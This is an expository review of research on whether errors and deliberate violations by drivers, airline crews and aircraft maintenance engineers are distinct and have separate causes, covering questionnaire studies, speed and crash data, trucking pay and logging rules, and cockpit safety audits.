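The cap is a good answer to anyone who rejects the DBQ only because its correlations are small. A widely cited 1994 review recommended giving up research on why some drivers have more accidents than others, for much the same reason. The best possible correlation is .58, so nobody should expect .5. Recorded traffic offences are a fairer comparison, and they correlate only .12 to .17 with police-recorded crashes.

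The cap also explains part of the gap between reported and recorded accidents. Violation scores correlated .13 with reported accidents, which is about 22 per cent of the .58 cap. The same percentage of the .37 cap for official records would be a correlation of about .08. The observed average was .04, which is compatible with .08 given so few drivers. For errors, the same calculation predicts about .06, but the observed average was −.03. The rarity of accidents could therefore account for the weak result on violations, but it accounts less well for the one on errors.

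They do not explain af Wåhlberg's own results, though. In the four samples in *The Manchester Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as predictor of road traffic accidents*, recorded accidents were more frequent than reported ones, so the cap was higher for recorded accidents and the DBQ should have predicted them better. It predicted them worse, which is the best single piece of evidence for common method variance.

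Some measures can predict recorded accidents even though accidents are rare. A separate study of bus drivers, af Wåhlberg's *Driver Celeration Behavior and the Prediction of Traffic Accidents*, measured how much each driver's speed changed on ordinary routes. This correlated at around .20 with accidents in a two-year period that were at least partly the driver's fault. The comparison with the DBQ is loose, because counting only culpable accidents removes some of the effect of chance. But the result suggests that measured behaviour can predict accidents better than a questionnaire.

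De Winter and colleagues tested their argument by combining surveys from the 975 new drivers, who had answered the DBQ four times in their first three years of driving. Within a single survey, reported accidents correlated .14 with violations and .11 with errors. With all four surveys combined, the correlations rose to .24 and .19, very close to what the cap predicts. Drivers reported an average of 0.18 accidents in a single survey, which gives a cap of .39, and 0.72 across all four, which gives .65. The correlation with violations was 36 per cent of the cap for a single survey and 37 per cent for all four.

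The rise confirms that rare events hold correlations down, but it does not answer af Wåhlberg's objection. If drivers differed in how readily they report accidents, and not in how many they have, combining surveys would still average out chance, and the correlation with DBQ scores would rise just as much. Only accident data from a source other than the drivers themselves could separate the two explanations.

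One DBQ item, on how often the driver has hit something while reversing, adds to the suspicion because it describes an accident. It correlated .31 with reported accidents in the combined data, which is unusually strong for a single item. But removing it lowered the correlation for errors only from .19 to .18.

### Speed on record

The results on recorded speed are better evidence for the distinction between errors and violations than any of the accident results. Recorded speed does not depend on what drivers admit, so common method variance cannot produce a correlation between speed and questionnaire answers. The cap on correlations with rare events, such as accidents, also does not apply to speed.

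De Winter and colleagues pooled 20 samples with 6,353 drivers, some in simulators and some in real cars, and found that violation scores correlated .24 with speed. Most of the drivers (5,047) came from one British-style road study, in which researchers measured speed unobtrusively and found a correlation of .23. A pooling method that gives the smaller studies more weight raised the overall correlation to .28.

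Error scores had a correlation of −.08 with speed (95 per cent interval −.14 to −.02), so drivers who reported more errors drove slightly more slowly, if anything. This is hard to explain if errors and violations are signs of a single tendency to drive badly. Error and violation scores had a correlation of .52 among the 975 new drivers. If errors were related to speed only through what they share with violations, their correlation with speed should be about .12, which is .52 multiplied by the .24 correlation between violations and speed. However, the −.08 figure comes from only 1,086 drivers in 16 mostly small samples.

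Many violation items ask about speeding, so the result mainly shows that people who say they speed do drive faster. It doesn't show whether people who admit to running red lights actually run them. In the large road study, drivers' answers to a single question about whether they were faster or slower than others correlated .21 with measured speed, nearly as strongly as the whole violations scale did.

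The correlation for errors would also be near zero if the errors scale measured nothing. To show that it measures something distinct, researchers need an outcome that errors predict but violations do not. One candidate is the score on a hazard perception test, which measures how well drivers spot developing dangers. In a study cited by De Winter and colleagues, these scores correlated about .35 with DBQ errors and about .10 with violations. Together with the speed results, this is reasonable evidence that the two scales measure different things, though the evidence about errors comes from much less data.

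The DBQ's errors scale may also measure errors poorly. New drivers' accident risk falls steeply in their first few years as their skill improves, but their DBQ error scores stay about the same. De Winter and colleagues suggest that people have difficulty remembering their own errors, or compare themselves with other drivers of the same experience. Violations should be easier to recall because they are deliberate. If they are right, the weak link between error scores and accidents may reflect poor measurement and doesn't show that errors are harmless. They put unintentional error among the causes of about half of road accidents.

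### Instrumented cars, offences and simulators

More recent work on everyday driving is less encouraging. In 2024 Thomas, Welsh and Morris compared questionnaire answers with data from UDRIVE, a study that recorded 96 car drivers over 131,462 trips and nearly 1.5 million kilometres. Drivers' answers about their choice of speed seldom matched how they drove, and many answer categories did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour. The DBQ violations and errors scales were both significantly related to speed, so speed may not separate violations from errors as clearly as the pooled figures suggest. Both scales explained little compared with traffic and other road conditions.

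Violations have a clearer advantage over errors when the outcome is offences. In one study that de Winter and colleagues describe, 50 drivers with a recent history of driving under the influence reported more violations than 106 non-offenders, but the groups did not differ significantly in errors. In the Queensland motorists' second survey, the offences they reported correlated .30 and .36 with the two kinds of violation, but only .07 with errors. *Behind the Wheel of a Truck Simulator* (Baran, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of registered offences in which drivers characterised by intentional violations were more likely to have offended than those characterised by unintentional errors.

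Their own pilot study compared a questionnaire about risky driving (not the DBQ) with behaviour in a simulator. Both distinguished truck drivers with more offences from those with fewer about equally well. But there were only 27 drivers, and the offences were self-reported, which gave the questionnaire an advantage because its answers were self-reported too.

Researchers can also test the distinction in a simulator, without a questionnaire. *Violations and errors during simulation-based driver training* (De Winter, Wieringa and colleagues, 2007) analysed 520 Dutch learners who had completed the same simulator lessons. Software recorded 52 kinds of failure, such as speeding, following too closely, drifting out of lane and stalling. Factor analysis produced two main groups, which the researchers called violations and errors. The violations were largely speeding and close following, and the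 errors were largely poor steering and other problems of vehicle control. Learners who completed tasks faster committed many more violations (a correlation of .71) and somewhat fewer errors (−.24).

The two factors correlated at only −.10, whereas questionnaire studies find correlations of .3 to .7 between errors and violations. This suggests that much of the overlap in DBQ scores comes from how people answer questions. The low correlation is the strongest evidence here that errors and violations form separate patterns, but it has three weaknesses.

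- The software could not record intent. The researchers relied on earlier questionnaire results to interpret the factors, and some failures landed in unexpected places. Approaching a red light too fast, for example, went with the errors, probably because the lights were hard to see in the simulator.
- The two factors explained only 12 per cent of the variation in failures, so most of what went wrong was specific to particular tasks or random.
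- When a learner failed a task for several reasons at once, the researchers counted only the first reason on their list. An attempt that involved both speeding and drifting out of lane therefore counted as one or the other, which would make violations and errors look less related than they were.

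## What drives violations, and what drives errors, on the road?

Separate patterns of violations and errors do not prove separate causes, so researchers have also measured possible causes of each. For violations, they have mostly measured drivers' attitudes, the opinions and habits of people around them, and pay and deadlines. For errors, they have mostly measured skills, such as spotting hazards early. Far more of the research concerns violations, and most of that uses the theory of planned behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen published in 1985.

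### The theory of planned behaviour

In this theory, behaviour depends mainly on intention, and intention depends on three things. Attitude is how good or bad a person thinks the act would be. The subjective norm, or social pressure, is whether people who matter to that person would approve. Perceived control is how easy or difficult the person expects the act to be. It also affects behaviour directly, because people sometimes fail to do what they intended when it turns out to be hard. Researchers usually estimate two equations:

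intention = *w*₁ × attitude + *w*₂ × social pressure + *w*₃ × perceived control

behaviour = *v*₁ × intention + *v*₂ × perceived control

The weights are standardized, so a weight of .5 means that when a variable rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same, the outcome rises by half a standard deviation.

Attitude comes from beliefs about consequences. For each consequence, researchers can multiply how likely the driver thinks it is by how good or bad he thinks it would be, then add the products. Suppose a driver thinks speeding is very likely to save time (3) and values that slightly (+1), but thinks a fine is unlikely (1) and would hate one (−3). The total is 3 − 3 = 0, so he is indifferent. Convincing him that fines are common would turn his attitude against speeding.

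The theory applies only to acts that a person can intend. Researchers cannot ask drivers how strongly they intend to overlook a cyclist, because nobody intends to do that. So although these studies can support the claim that attitudes lead to violations, they cannot rule out that attitudes also contribute to errors.

### 881 drivers and four scenarios

Parker, Manstead and colleagues (1992), in *Intention to commit driving violations*, applied the theory to drinking and driving, speeding, close following and risky overtaking. Parker describes the method in *Intentions to violate*. Interviewers questioned 881 drivers from four towns, with quotas for age, sex, region and distance from a motorway. Each driver read four short scenarios, each with a line drawing so that everyone pictured much the same scene. A pilot study had identified the consequences people mentioned most often, three good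 and three bad for each violation, and six people or groups whose approval might matter, including the driver's partner, the police and the "typical young male driver".

For all four violations, intention was more closely related to social pressure than to attitude. Adding perceived control improved the predictions. The three variables explained 47 per cent of the variation in intentions to speed and 32 per cent for risky overtaking. A second paper on the same drivers, *Determinants of intention to commit driving violations* (Parker, Manstead and colleagues, 1992), identified attitudes that distinguished younger drivers from older ones, who have fewer accidents.

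These results fit the traditional view that violations have social and motivational causes. But the drivers were reporting what they intended to do in imaginary scenes, and they reported their attitudes in the same interview.

### 598 drivers over three months

In *Drivers' Compliance with Speed Limits*, Elliott, Armitage and Baughan (2003) asked British drivers about keeping to the limit in built-up areas, then asked them three months later how often they had done so. The delay makes it harder for drivers simply to match their earlier answers.

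Age, sex, mileage and socio-economic group explained 15 per cent of the variation in intentions, and adding the theory's three variables raised this to 63 per cent. For reported behaviour three months later, the figure rose from 17 to 49 per cent. The weights were:

| | Weight on intention | Direct weight on behaviour | Total effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | .11 | none assumed | .05 |
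| Social pressure | .25 | none assumed | .12 |
| Perceived control | .53 | .23 | .47 |
| Intention | | .46 | .46 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two if attitude and social pressure act only through intention, as the theory assumes. For attitude, the total is .11 × .46, or .05. For perceived control, it is .53 × .46 + .23, or .47. So whether drivers thought they could keep to the limit mattered about nine times as much as whether they thought doing so was a good idea.

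This fits poorly with the claim that violations come from attitudes and errors from limits of skill. Perceived control is a belief about one's own ability, and Elliott and colleagues suggested raising it with methods that resemble skills training, such as breaking the task into steps and practising with guidance. If drivers really find it hard to hold 30 mph on a wide, straight road, speeding there has the kind of cause usually linked to errors.

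The weight on control is probably too high, though. One control item asked drivers whether they thought they could keep to the limit, and one intention item asked how likely they were to keep to it. A driver who expected to speed might give a low answer to both. The researchers checked that attitude, social pressure and control were statistically distinct, but left the intention items out of that check. Some drivers may also excuse their speeding by saying that complying is difficult.

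Control mattered most among drivers who had seldom complied before. Its weight on later behaviour was .39 for them, .24 for drivers with average past compliance and a non-significant .10 for those who had usually complied. Elliott and colleagues think that frequent compliers act from habit, with little conscious planning. This is plausible, but these drivers also gave similar answers to one another, which leaves less variation for any variable to explain.

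The sample was also unlike the drivers who violate most. Only 19 per cent of the 5,000 people contacted replied to the first questionnaire, and the 598 who completed both had an average age of 51.

### From intentions to measured speed

All the behaviour in that study was self-reported, so common method variance could have inflated the results. A 1997 study by Parker suggests how much. She recorded the speeds of 726 drivers and later interviewed 318 of them at home. Elliott, Armitage and Baughan report in *Applications of the theory of planned behaviour to drivers' speeding behaviour* that the theory explained 56 to 63 per cent of the variation in how much these drivers said they sped, but only 10 to 11 per cent of the variation in their measured speeds.

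Elliott and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the measurements, because a car's speed at one spot depends on traffic and other temporary conditions. They had 74 drivers use a simulator and recorded how much of a 5 km urban route each one drove at more than 33 mph in a 30 mph zone. The theory's variables, measured a week earlier, explained 24 percentage points of the variation in speeding beyond age, sex and mileage. Chance alone would contribute about 5 of those points with so few drivers, but the rest is still more than Parker found on the road.

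Other work indicates that intentions do predict what drivers do, but much less well than questionnaires suggest. Rowe, Andrews and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying beliefs underlying pre-drivers' intentions to take risks*, cite correlations between intention and speeding of .67 to .76 when drivers report their own speeding, .48 in a simulator and .41 on real roads. The real-road correlation means that intention accounts for about 17 per cent of the variation in speeding.

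### What other drivers do

A driver may know that his family disapproves of speeding and also believe that everybody on the ring road does it. Psychologists call beliefs about what other people do descriptive norms, and beliefs about what they approve of subjective norms. Forward (2009), in *The theory of planned behaviour*, surveyed 275 drivers about speeding in a built-up area and dangerous overtaking. Descriptive norms improved the prediction of drivers' intentions to do each, even after she accounted for attitude, social pressure and control. An earlier meta-analysis of 14 studies, on behaviours such as dieting and binge drinking, found an average gain in prediction of 5 percentage points.

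We would expect this if routine violations spread by example. Forward also cites work suggesting that drivers adjust their speed to the cars near them. But the behaviour may cause the belief instead. In a 1992 study she describes, drivers who regularly committed certain violations and errors tended to overestimate how many others did the same. Thinking that other drivers misjudge gaps doesn't make a driver misjudge one, so the overestimate for errors must arise some other way, perhaps because people judge others by themselves. Drivers who speed may be doing this too.

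The strongest of the theory's three variables differs from study to study:

| Study | Intention | Variation explained | Strongest predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parker and colleagues | Speeding | 47% | Perceived control |
| Parker and colleagues | Risky overtaking | 32% | Social pressure |
| Elliott and colleagues | Keeping to the limit | 63%, including age, sex, mileage and socio-economic group | Perceived control |
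| Wallén Warner and Åberg (2008) | Speeding | 31% | Social pressure |
| Forward | Speeding | 47% | Attitude |
| Rowe and colleagues | Speeding, drink-driving, phone use and driving very tired | 41% to 69% | Attitude |

Some of the disagreement comes from measurement. Researchers can ask people for their overall attitude or calculate it from separate beliefs, and Wallén Warner and Åberg showed that the two methods can give very different results. The participants differ too, since Rowe and colleagues studied teenagers who did not yet drive independently. Together, these three factors do seem to predict intentions to violate. It is still unclear which matters most, and an organization would need to know that if it wanted to change only one.

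### Do attitudes come first?

Attitudes might correlate with speeding because drivers who already speed come to approve of it to justify their own behavior. Studies of people who have not started driving are useful here because these people have no driving of their own to justify. In research that Rowe and colleagues review, people's intentions to speed before driving correlated at .28 with their violations a year later, when they were driving on their own. In another study, attitudes to speeding predicted violations three years later, with a correlation of .33 for people who had been learning to drive and .13 for those who had not begun.

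So the attitudes can come before the driving, but a third factor may still produce both. Among 11- to 16-year-olds, risky attitudes go with sensation seeking, the taste for new and intense experiences. A teenager who likes thrills may both approve of speeding and later do it, so persuading him that speeding is wrong might change his survey answers without changing his driving. When drivers' attitudes, perceived social pressure and perceived control change, their intentions to speed change too, which a fixed trait could not easily explain. But an event such as a friend's crash might cause all of these changes. The firmest evidence on cause comes from experiments that change attitudes or intentions and then measure behaviour.

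### Pay and deadlines

Incentives are another cause in the traditional account, and professional drivers are the best group for testing this because employers and police keep records on them. American long-distance carriers usually pay drivers by the mile or by the load. This rewards speeding, a violation, and long hours, which cause fatigue and therefore errors.

In February 1997 the trucking firm J.B. Hunt raised its drivers' pay by an average of 39 per cent. An early analysis linked the higher rate to about 50 per cent fewer crashes over the following 13 months, according to the National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024). But the firm had also begun hiring more experienced drivers. Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer controlled for experience in *Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety* (2006) and still found that crashes fell among drivers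 who had worked under both pay rates. They also found that higher pay made drivers less likely to leave, and that this lower turnover reduced crashes only by keeping older and more experienced drivers, so part of the benefit of higher pay came through skill.

J.B. Hunt said that it would keep only its safest existing drivers, and the study had no comparison firm. Other results conflict. *Truck Driver Compensation and Crash Risk* compared drivers who had crashed with similar drivers who had not. The odds of a crash were 2.3 to 3.5 times as high for drivers paid by a mixture of miles and loads as for drivers paid by the hour. The odds for mixed pay also differed from those for pay only by the mile or only by the load. Those schemes also reward distance or deliveries, so the incentive to hurry cannot be the whole explanation. In a 2018 sample of large carriers, those with above-average pay rates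 had more crashes. The National Academies committee concluded that the evidence for a causal effect of pay on fatigue and crashes was "not persuasive".

Comparisons within the industry will also miss much of any effect, because nearly every American long-distance driver is paid some kind of piece rate. Crash records are limited too, because a crash can result from speeding, dozing or both.

Evidence on deadlines is more specific to violations. In a 2010 survey of long-distance truck drivers, 15 per cent said that they often received unrealistic delivery schedules. These drivers were 7.5 times more likely than the others to report often driving more than 10 mph over the limit. Both answers were self-reported, and a driver might blame the schedule for speeding he would have done anyway. But among drivers carrying produce or refrigerated goods out of Florida, researchers estimated that 33 to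 43 per cent could not meet their schedules without either speeding or exceeding the limits on working hours. These are situational violations, and changing the drivers' attitudes would not make the schedules possible to meet legally.

The best evidence on time pressure comes from a US rule that, from December 2017, required nearly all heavy trucks to keep electronic logs of working hours, which are harder to falsify than paper ones. Scott, Balthrop and Miller analysed four million roadside inspections from before and after the change, using eight large carriers that had already installed the devices as a control group. According to the University of Arkansas' summary, *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, violations of the hours rules fell by 43 per cent among carriers with a single truck, but unsafe-driving violations such as speeding and close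 following rose by 26 per cent. Crashes among small carriers did not fall. Balthrop's explanation, in the University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*, is that drivers tried to fit their routes into the time they had left.

The head of a trucking data firm disputed this in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, saying that speeding violations had dropped dramatically. He compared the eight months before strict enforcement began in April 2018 with the eight months after. But the mandate already applied for more than three months of his "before" period, and his figures cover the whole industry, so they could fall even if violations rose among the smallest carriers. The study with a control group is more convincing. It shows that a change in working conditions can alter recorded violations within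 months, too soon for drivers' values to have changed much. Nobody counted errors separately, so we don't know whether the same drivers made fewer of them because they were less tired.

### Skill and errors

If errors come from limits of skill, measures of skill should predict errors better than violations, and measures of motivation should predict violations better than errors. The hazard perception scores discussed earlier fit the first prediction, with correlations of about .35 with DBQ errors and .10 with violations. A study of 101 drivers cited by de Winter and colleagues fits the second. In that study, sensation seeking correlated .29 with violations and −.07 with errors.

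The second result is also evidence against a bias in how people answer. If drivers who admit to one failing tend to admit to others, those who reported a taste for thrills should have reported more errors too.

The sensation-seeking study is small, so the true correlations could be from about .10 to .46 for violations and −.26 to .13 for errors. Even so, chance would not easily produce such a large difference between the two. But skill and sensation-seeking leave most of the variation unexplained, since a correlation of .35 accounts for 12 per cent of it and one of .29 for about 8 per cent.

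Accident investigations add some evidence that does not depend on questionnaires. In a 1977 British study of drivers who caused accidents, 25 per cent of men and 12 per cent of women had been going too fast for the conditions. Errors of skill were recorded nearly twice as often for women as for men. Women at the time may have had less practice, which would support a link between skill and errors. Driving instructors' ratings have mostly correlated weakly with DBQ scores, but these ratings are less helpful as evidence because instructors tend to rate the same driver differently on different days.

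Practice should then reduce errors, but new drivers' DBQ error scores stay flat over their first few years. If the scores stay flat because people forget their own errors, the errors scale is also less trustworthy when its results match expectations, as they did for hazard perception.

### Causes that could raise both

Violation scores rise somewhat over the same early years, as do traffic citations. De Winter and colleagues attribute this to higher mileage and growing self-confidence. If they are right, gaining skill reduces errors but also makes drivers confident enough to break rules. Feeling competent similarly predicted violations among the North Sea oil workers. A training course that made drivers more confident could also reduce errors while increasing violations.

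Haste and impulsiveness could increase violations and errors together, but the studies of pay and schedules cannot test this because they seldom record both for the same driver.

The evidence is better for fatigue. In studies that put cameras and sensors in working trucks, drivers who had slept less than seven hours drifted out of their lane more often after eight hours at the wheel. Drivers who caused a crash or near-crash had slept over an hour less than usual in the preceding 24 hours. These are errors, but some of the fatigue behind them comes from drivers deliberately breaking the rules on working hours. In surveys at two weigh stations, drivers who reported dozing at the wheel in the past week had about twice the odds of reporting that they drove more than 11 hours a day.

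Attitudes may therefore contribute to errors indirectly. Rowe and colleagues found that attitude strongly predicted teenagers' intentions to drive while very tired or while holding a phone. Someone who thinks either is acceptable is more likely to do it, and so more likely to miss a give-way sign unintentionally.

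## What has been observed in cockpits and aircraft maintenance?

Airlines can record a crew's errors and violations on the same flight using a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA). A trained observer sits in the cockpit of an ordinary scheduled flight and writes down what the crew does.

The method goes back to 1994, when Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether its training in crew resource management (roughly, how pilots share work, communicate and check each other) affected what they did on ordinary flights. Researchers at the University of Texas observed more than 450 flights. In 1996, at Continental Airlines, the researchers also began recording errors and "threats", which are things outside the crew's control that make the flight harder, such as a thunderstorm, a malfunction or an awkward instruction from air traffic control.

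### How observers record errors and violations

Klinect, Murray and colleagues write in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* that pilots might "fake good performance" if they suspect that the observer is assessing them. To prevent this, observers record no names, flight numbers or dates, and any crew can refuse to take part. The airline and the pilots' association sign an agreement that nobody will use the data to discipline pilots. After more than 2,200 flights, Klinect and colleagues knew of no airline that had disciplined a pilot over something an observer saw.

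Most observers are pilots from the same airline, with about five days of training. They often spend three or four hours writing up one flight. A panel of airline staff then checks the records against the airline's procedures and removes wrongly recorded errors, such as a pilot omitting a callout that no written procedure required.

*Models of Threat, Error, and CRM in Flight Operations* (Helmreich, Klinect and Wilhelm, 1999) divides crew errors into five types. Intentional noncompliance is consciously departing from a standard procedure or regulation, such as leaving out a required briefing. Procedural errors are slips, lapses and mistakes in following a procedure. Communication errors involve misheard or misunderstood information, and proficiency errors come from a lack of knowledge or flying skill. Operational decision errors are choices that no rule covers but that add unnecessary risk,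 such as flying into bad weather. LOSA researchers call all five "errors", but intentional noncompliance is a violation in Reason's sense.

Observing crews is a considerable improvement on the DBQ because pilots don't have to remember or admit their errors, and an observer can record errors the crew never noticed.

### What observers cannot see

Observers can't see intent. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) quotes James Klinect, who runs the company that conducts most of these audits, as telling a safety conference in 2013, "We can't get in the guy's head." Some crews openly discuss which procedure they are about to break. Otherwise, the observer has to infer intent from what the crew does. If a crew misses the same callout four or five times in one phase of flight, the observer records one act of intentional noncompliance.

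This rule can misclassify a very forgetful crew as breaking the rules, or a crew that silently decides to skip one callout as having forgotten it. The first misclassification matters more here because it would make noncompliance look more closely related to error than it is.

The same observer also records both. Someone who has just watched a crew skip a checklist may look harder for other faults, which would create a correlation, much as common method variance does in questionnaires. Despite the safeguards, some pilots probably also behave better with a colleague sitting behind them, so the true rate of noncompliance may be higher than the recorded rate.

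### Crews that break rules make more errors

By 2013 Klinect's company had collected more than 20,000 observations at over 70 airlines. Observers recorded at least one act of intentional noncompliance on 49 per cent of the flights. Many of these acts look trivial, such as omitting an altitude callout or running a checklist from memory, but some look more serious, such as continuing to land when the procedures required the crew to abandon the approach.

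Werfelman reports that noncompliant crews were two to three times as likely as others to make unintentional errors or to mismanage threats. The averages for unintentional errors were:

| Acts of intentional noncompliance on the flight | Unintentional errors per flight | Ratio to flights with none |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | |
| One | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Two or more | 7.5 | 3.6 |

Whether a crew broke a rule is therefore quite a good predictor of how many errors it made. This is evidence against the strong form of the pattern claim, that errors and violations vary separately. It is consistent with the overlap in drivers' DBQ scores, and here the overlap cannot come from how people answer questionnaires. It fits less well with the Dutch driving simulator results, where errors and violations were almost unrelated.

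### Do the violations cause the errors?

The link could arise because breaking a rule creates the conditions for an error, because some crews do more of both, or because difficult flights produce both.

Of the possible explanations, flight difficulty fits the data worst. Flights in all three groups had about the same average number of threats. Figures from three airlines in Helmreich and colleagues' paper also count against it. The airline with the most threats per flight (3.3) had the fewest errors (0.86), and the airline with the fewest threats (0.4) had the most errors (2.5). Three airlines is a small sample, and threat counts measure difficulty crudely because a violent thunderstorm counts the same as an awkward speed instruction. A tired crew may also find an easy flight hard. But if difficulty explained most of the link, the noncompliant flights should have had noticeably more threats.

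A violation could lead to an error. Werfelman describes a flight on which air traffic control told the crew of a Boeing 777 to hold 160 knots on the approach. The captain wanted the aircraft stable by 1,500 feet, so he told the first officer to ignore the instruction, and they set 126 knots. The first officer offered to set 160, but the captain refused, and he never told the controllers. Anyone using the assigned speed to judge the distance between aircraft would then have been assuming the wrong speed.

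However, direct chains of this kind seem too rare to explain the averages. Klinect said that about 20 per cent of noncompliant acts were mismanaged, which in LOSA means that they led to a further error or an "undesired aircraft state" such as an unstable approach. Flights with one noncompliant act averaged 1.8 more unintentional errors than flights with none (3.9 compared with 2.1). If a fifth of those acts each led to one further error, they would add 0.2 errors per flight, or about 11 per cent of the difference. Each mismanaged act would have to lead to nine errors to explain the whole difference.

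This calculation probably understates the effect of violations, because observers can link an error to a violation only when they can see the connection. If a captain skips the briefing, the first officer might be unsure of the plan for the rest of the flight, and nobody would trace a wrong turn an hour later back to the briefing. Still, the gap is large enough that much of it probably has causes other than violations leading directly to errors.

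That leaves differences between crews, or between the airlines they work for. Crews whom observers rated poor or marginal at monitoring and cross-checking were twice as likely to have mismanaged errors and undesired aircraft states. Crews who are casual about checking each other may well be casual about procedures too. Airlines also differ, and if some have both more violations and more errors than others, pooling data from 70 airlines would produce a link between violations and errors even if the two were unrelated within every airline.

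The best way to separate these explanations would be to observe the same pilots several times and compare each pilot's compliant and noncompliant flights. If errors rose only on the noncompliant flights, the pilot's general habits could not explain the increase. But the audits record no names, so researchers can't match flights to pilots. To do that, they would have to give up some of the anonymity that persuades pilots to behave normally.

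### Careless crews or bad procedures?

Noncompliance also varies within airlines. In one airline that Helmreich and colleagues studied, it made up 17 per cent of errors in one fleet and 53 per cent in another. These are shares of all errors, so the gap could be partly because the second fleet made fewer errors of other kinds. Still, it is hard to explain by pilots' personalities unless the airline assigned its rule-breakers to particular aircraft. Helmreich and colleagues suggest two causes, a culture of disregard for rules and badly designed procedures, and think that both are usually present.

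The US Air Mobility Command, which runs the air force's transport and tanker aircraft, favours the second explanation. In *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety*, Cord and Powell analysed 700 of its LOSA observations from 2019 to 2023. Crews were intentionally noncompliant at least once on 40 per cent of flights, compared with 49 per cent at airlines. Most cases involved checklists or the division of work between the pilot flying and the pilot monitoring. Crews mismanaged a noncompliant act on only 10 per cent of flights, and these acts rarely led to an undesired state.

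Cord and Powell therefore treat noncompliance as a sign of a flawed process. The command has since simplified checklists, changed procedures and improved aircraft systems. These are the remedies one would expect for situational violations, and they rely on design rather than on changing pilots' attitudes.

I would not conclude much about safety from the 10 per cent, though.

Skipping a check does harm only on the rare flight where the check would have found a problem, so 700 flights can't show that skipping it is safe. Cord and Powell also don't report whether noncompliant crews made more unintentional errors, or whether noncompliance fell after the changes.

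After its 1996 audit, Continental trained every pilot in managing errors and made other changes across the company. According to a Continental captain whom Klinect and colleagues quote, an audit in 2000 found better use of checklists and 70 per cent fewer approaches that failed the airline's criteria for stability. But there was no comparison airline, so the changes may not have caused the improvement. An approach can also become unstable either because pilots fly poorly or because they decide to ignore the criteria, and the result doesn't show whether pilots flew better or ignored the criteria less often.

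### Crews' views of safety culture

*The link between safety attitudes and observed performance in flight operations* (Sexton and Klinect, 2017) provides better evidence for a shared cause. During an audit, crews completed a short questionnaire about morale, job satisfaction and the airline's safety culture, and trained observers recorded how the same crews flew.

Crews with positive views of the safety culture committed fewer violations than crews with negative views. They also caught more errors before they had consequences, and had fewer chains of errors and undesired aircraft states. The differences were generally a standard deviation or more. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of one standard deviation means the average crew in the better group did better than about 84 per cent of crews in the other. Morale and job satisfaction showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

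Pilots reported their own attitudes and observers recorded their behaviour, so common method variance is a much smaller problem here than in the driving surveys. Under the traditional account, attitudes should be related to violations, but there is no reason for them to be related to how well a crew handles errors.

However, crews can catch more of their errors without making fewer. A good safety culture might encourage a first officer to speak up when the captain sets the wrong altitude, without making the captain any less likely to set it. It is also uncertain whether a good safety culture causes better flying. Careful pilots may think better of their airline, or good training and workable procedures may improve both pilots' opinions of the airline and their flying.

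### Shortcuts and lapses in aircraft maintenance

Maintenance engineers mostly work without an observer, so the evidence about them relies more on what they report. In late 1998 the agency that became the Australian Transport Safety Bureau sent a questionnaire to about 4,600 licensed aircraft maintenance engineers. ATSB (2001) received 1,359 replies, and 610 engineers described an event that could have endangered an aircraft or a worker. Analysts classified the unsafe acts using Reason's categories, then examined which contributing factors each kind tended to go with:

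| Unsafe act | Share of unsafe acts | Most closely related factors |
|---|---|---|
| Memory lapse | 18% | Pressure, then fatigue |
| Procedure shortcut | 16% | Pressure, then equipment |
| Slip | 13% | Equipment and fatigue |
| Knowledge-based error | 12% | Training |
| Rule-based error | 11% | Procedures, coordination and previous errors |

The bureau calls a violation a "procedure shortcut". Time pressure was the factor most closely related to both shortcuts and memory lapses, and equipment problems were related to both shortcuts and slips. This counts against the view that violations and errors have separate causes, because shortcuts should then have factors of their own. Training deficiencies were strongly related to knowledge-based errors, as the traditional account predicts, but that makes knowledge-based errors look as different from memory lapses as from violations.

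In *Associations between errors and contributing factors in aircraft maintenance*, Hobbs and Williamson analysed 619 occurrences, probably from much the same reports. They also found each type of error had its own set of contributing factors. This supports matching the remedy to the type of failure, but using more types than just errors and violations.

The survey is limited because fewer than a third of the engineers replied, nearly half of the events were more than a year old, and an engineer who took a shortcut may prefer to blame a deadline. None of the nine most common factors was an attitude or a social norm, so the analysis can't show how much those contributed. However, many engineers thought management accepted minor rule violations when there was work to finish.

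Some of the reports show how a violation leads to an error. About 28 per cent of the occurrences involved two events, and shortcuts tended to occur together with errors. In one case, an engineer disconnected a plug to make a job easier, although the manual did not allow it. He didn't record this, but left a movable work stand nearby as a reminder. Somebody moved the stand, and he remembered the plug only after he got home.

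A lapse can also come before a violation. Another engineer forgot to fill an engine's oil tank, then skipped the engine's ground test because he was short of time. The violation removed the check that could have caught the lapse, and the engine was damaged and needed extensive repairs.

Observers have since tried a version of LOSA in maintenance, following engineers through 56 routine checks at a British airline. On half of the checks, the engineers did not use the checklist or worksheet. They said the lists were too long, did not follow the order in which they worked, and included tasks they could not finish in the time allowed. Training engineers on the importance of checklists would not have fixed these problems.

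### Does safety climate affect both?

Safety climate is what workers think of their organization's approach to safety, including its procedures, supervision and communication. Gerard Fogarty and his colleagues have tested its effect on errors and violations in a series of surveys of Australian military maintenance workers.

Fogarty and Worth, in *Modelling Errors and Violations in High-Risk Industries*, describe three surveys. The first two, with 448 and 106 respondents, measured only errors. In the second, workers reported fewer errors when they thought better of the organization's attitude to safety (a correlation of −.27), its communication (−.30), support from co-workers (−.33) and its documentation (−.21). They reported more errors when they were stressed (.38), tired (.25) or in poor psychological health (.28).

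The third survey, of 307 workers from the army, navy and air force, also measured violations. In Fogarty and Worth's model of the answers, safety climate affected violations directly but errors only indirectly, and violations were linked to errors. Fogarty and Worth concluded that errors and violations have "different origins".

Attitudes and norms matter for violations in this kind of work. In a study of 307 maintenance workers based on the theory of planned behaviour, intentions, group norms and personal attitudes together explained 50 per cent of the variation in reported violations. Management's attitude to safety was also important. But workers also broke rules they did not want to break, and in interviews for Fogarty and Worth's research they blamed shortages and work pressure. They did not think their shortcuts were unsafe, because they trusted their own skill.

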